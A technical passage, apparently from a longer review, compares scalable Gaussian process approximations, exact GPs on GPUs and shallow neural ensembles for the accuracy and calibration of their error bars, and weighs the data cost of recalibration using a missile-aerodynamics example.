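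The approximation can make the error bars too narrow. Suppose the only landmark is at input 0, with a length scale and an output scale of 1. At input 1 the approximate prior variance is $0.607^2 = 0.37$ instead of 1, and at input 3 it is almost zero, as if the function there were already known. A correction called FITC adds the missing variance back at each training point. In *Low-rank Low Precision Training of Gaussian Processes*, Poguntke, Oktay and colleagues (2026) used FITC on nine large datasets and matched the reference accuracy in much less training time, although the number of landmarks needed varied. FITC restores the variance independently at each point, so it can't recover the lost correlations between neighbours.

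Sparse variational GPs, the most widely used type, tend to fail in the opposite direction. They maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains that with too few inducing points they underfit and overestimate the noise variance. As with the GPs on enzyme inhibitors, coverage may be about right on average even when the predictions are poor. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, tightened the bound and matched or beat the standard version with the same amount of computation. *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that more structured approximations partly correct the noise estimate.

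In *gp2Scale*, Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) compared several approximations with an exact GP on 20,000 points of United States topography. They scored the error bars with CRPS, a proper scoring rule in the units of the output, where lower is better.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse variational GP | 266.5 | 148.0 |
| Variational nearest-neighbour GP | 236.0 | 175.5 |
| Kernel interpolation on a grid | 206.3 | 117.3 |
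| Vecchia (each point depends on a few neighbours) | 150.0 | 78.4 |
| Exact GP with a flexible kernel | 136.3 | 63.8 |

The nearest-neighbour GP was more accurate than the sparse variational GP but had a worse CRPS, so the problem must have been its error bars. If its errors were Gaussian, constant error bars of the right width would give it a CRPS of about 133, better than the sparse variational GP's. Recalibration can therefore change the ranking even among GPs. The exact GP's lead is also partly due to its kernel, which could vary across the map.

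Exact GPs can now handle far more than the 10,000 points once thought practical. Noack and colleagues used kernels that can return exactly zero, so most of the covariance matrix is zeros, and fitted 10 million temperature readings on 1,024 GPUs. Each step took 477 seconds, and they estimate that a full run would take about a week. Their unfinished run had an RMSE of 2.851, 0.3% lower than the Vecchia approximation's 2.860. They did not score the error bars on these data. They recommend approximations when time or hardware is limited.

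Iterative solvers avoid the factorisation by improving a trial solution through repeated matrix-vector products. Zhao and Sarin (2025), in *nuGPR*, usually needed only 2 to 10 iterations of order $n^2$ each. Their GPU program also approximates the weaker parts of the matrix, and it took up to 2 times less time and 12 times less memory than GPyTorch, a leading GP library. It estimates the log determinant from random vectors and replaces the logarithm of each eigenvalue $x$ with

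$$\log x \approx \frac{3(x^2-1)}{x^2+4x+1}$$

This approximation of $\log x$ is accurate near $x=1$ but gives −2.88 instead of −4.61 at $x=0.01$. A preconditioner, a rough inverse applied first, brings the eigenvalues closer to 1. Any remaining error distorts the complexity penalty, and therefore the fitted noise and output scale, so the error bars can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate.

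Another approach splits the data among small GPs. With 20 groups of 392 points, the missile factorisation would take 400 times fewer operations. However, multiplying the groups' predicted densities gives overconfident predictions far from the data, where each small GP returns to its prior standard deviation of 1 but the product of 20 has a standard deviation of only 0.22. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) improved the uncertainty of such models with a calibration step that did not reduce their accuracy or efficiency. Larger groups lowered both the RMSE and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and 200 to 400 points per group balanced these gains well against training time.

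When the inputs form a grid, some kernels reduce computation in a different way, by splitting the large matrix into one small matrix per input variable. The missile training data formed a grid with gaps. *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026), which adapts GPs to incomplete grids, reports that fitting the kernel took an average of 2.16 hours per molecule on 36 CPU cores, across ten molecules.

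### Cheaper ensembles

Shallow ensembles, whose members differ only in the last layer, avoid most of the computation that extra members would add. In the missile network, the last layer holds about 1,550 of the 101,000 weights, so a shallow ensemble of sixteen members would have only 23% more weights than a single network. Nobody has tested a shallow ensemble on the missile data.

Ensemble members that share layers also share any errors those layers cause, but joint training on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can compensate. With this loss, Schäfer and colleagues got better calibration from ensembles with shared layers than from ensembles of randomly initialised models.

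The saving is smaller for outputs that are derivatives, such as atomic forces. To get the uncertainty of the forces, a program must differentiate each ensemble member's energy separately, so the computation again grows with the number of members. Schäfer and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training first on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the energies, then briefly fine-tuning the whole model with the NLL of the forces included. This cut training time by up to 96% with a negligible loss of calibration.

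*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (Stephenson, 2026) uses a neural network to compute a short list of features and builds a GP kernel from their products. The model inverts a matrix with one row and column per feature, so its computation time grows linearly with the number of training points, $n$. But the flexible kernel needs larger training subsets than a standard kernel to avoid overfitting.

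### What recalibration costs

Yang and Yee recalibrated all their ensembles within 60 seconds. The 980 held-out points were more valuable than the computing time, since they would have enlarged the training set by an eighth. Yang and Yee had already used those points to tune the networks, so recalibration required no further data. Reusing them carries a small risk. A design chosen for its low error on those points may do slightly worse on other data, which would make the fitted factor too low.

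Whether held-out data are worth their cost depends on how wrong the error bars are. Suppose the RMSE falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the calibration set is large enough to fix the scale factor accurately. Recalibration then improves the NLL overall only if the raw model's scale factor lies outside these limits:

| Share of data held out | NLL cost of the lost training data | Worthwhile if $s$ is below | Or above |
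|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.64 |

By the same rule, using the missile study's 980 points for recalibration loses about 0.06 nats. The fitted factors imply that recalibration gains 0.11 nats for the two-member ensemble and 1.56 nats for the sixteen-member ensemble, so it was worthwhile for both.

Small datasets have less data to spare for tuning and recalibration. Kumar and Borovitskiy set aside 20% of the sensors to choose among their GPs, which left 50% for training instead of 70%. Under the rule, training on fewer sensors loses 0.17 nats, which could explain more than half of the 0.23 to 0.28 nats they lost on the three smallest graphs. In London, that 20% was about ten sensors, too few to estimate a scale factor well.

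An exact GP can avoid this trade-off with the leave-one-out shortcut. Once the matrix inverse is available, computing all 7,840 leave-one-out errors for a missile coefficient takes about a hundredth of a second, whereas refactorising the matrix for each omitted point would take about a day. Ginsbourger and Schärer extend the shortcut to groups of points, but it saves much less time when the groups are fewer and larger, because ten groups would need only ten factorisations without it. The shortcut keeps the kernel settings fixed, so each omitted point still slightly influences its own prediction.

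An ensemble has no such shortcut, because removing a point changes the course of training. Five-fold cross-validation would provide an error for every point without permanently giving up any data, but it requires training five more ensembles, each on 80% of the data. For the two-member missile ensemble, that would add about 9.6 hours to the original 2.4, for a total of 12.0 hours, compared with 10.9 for the GP.
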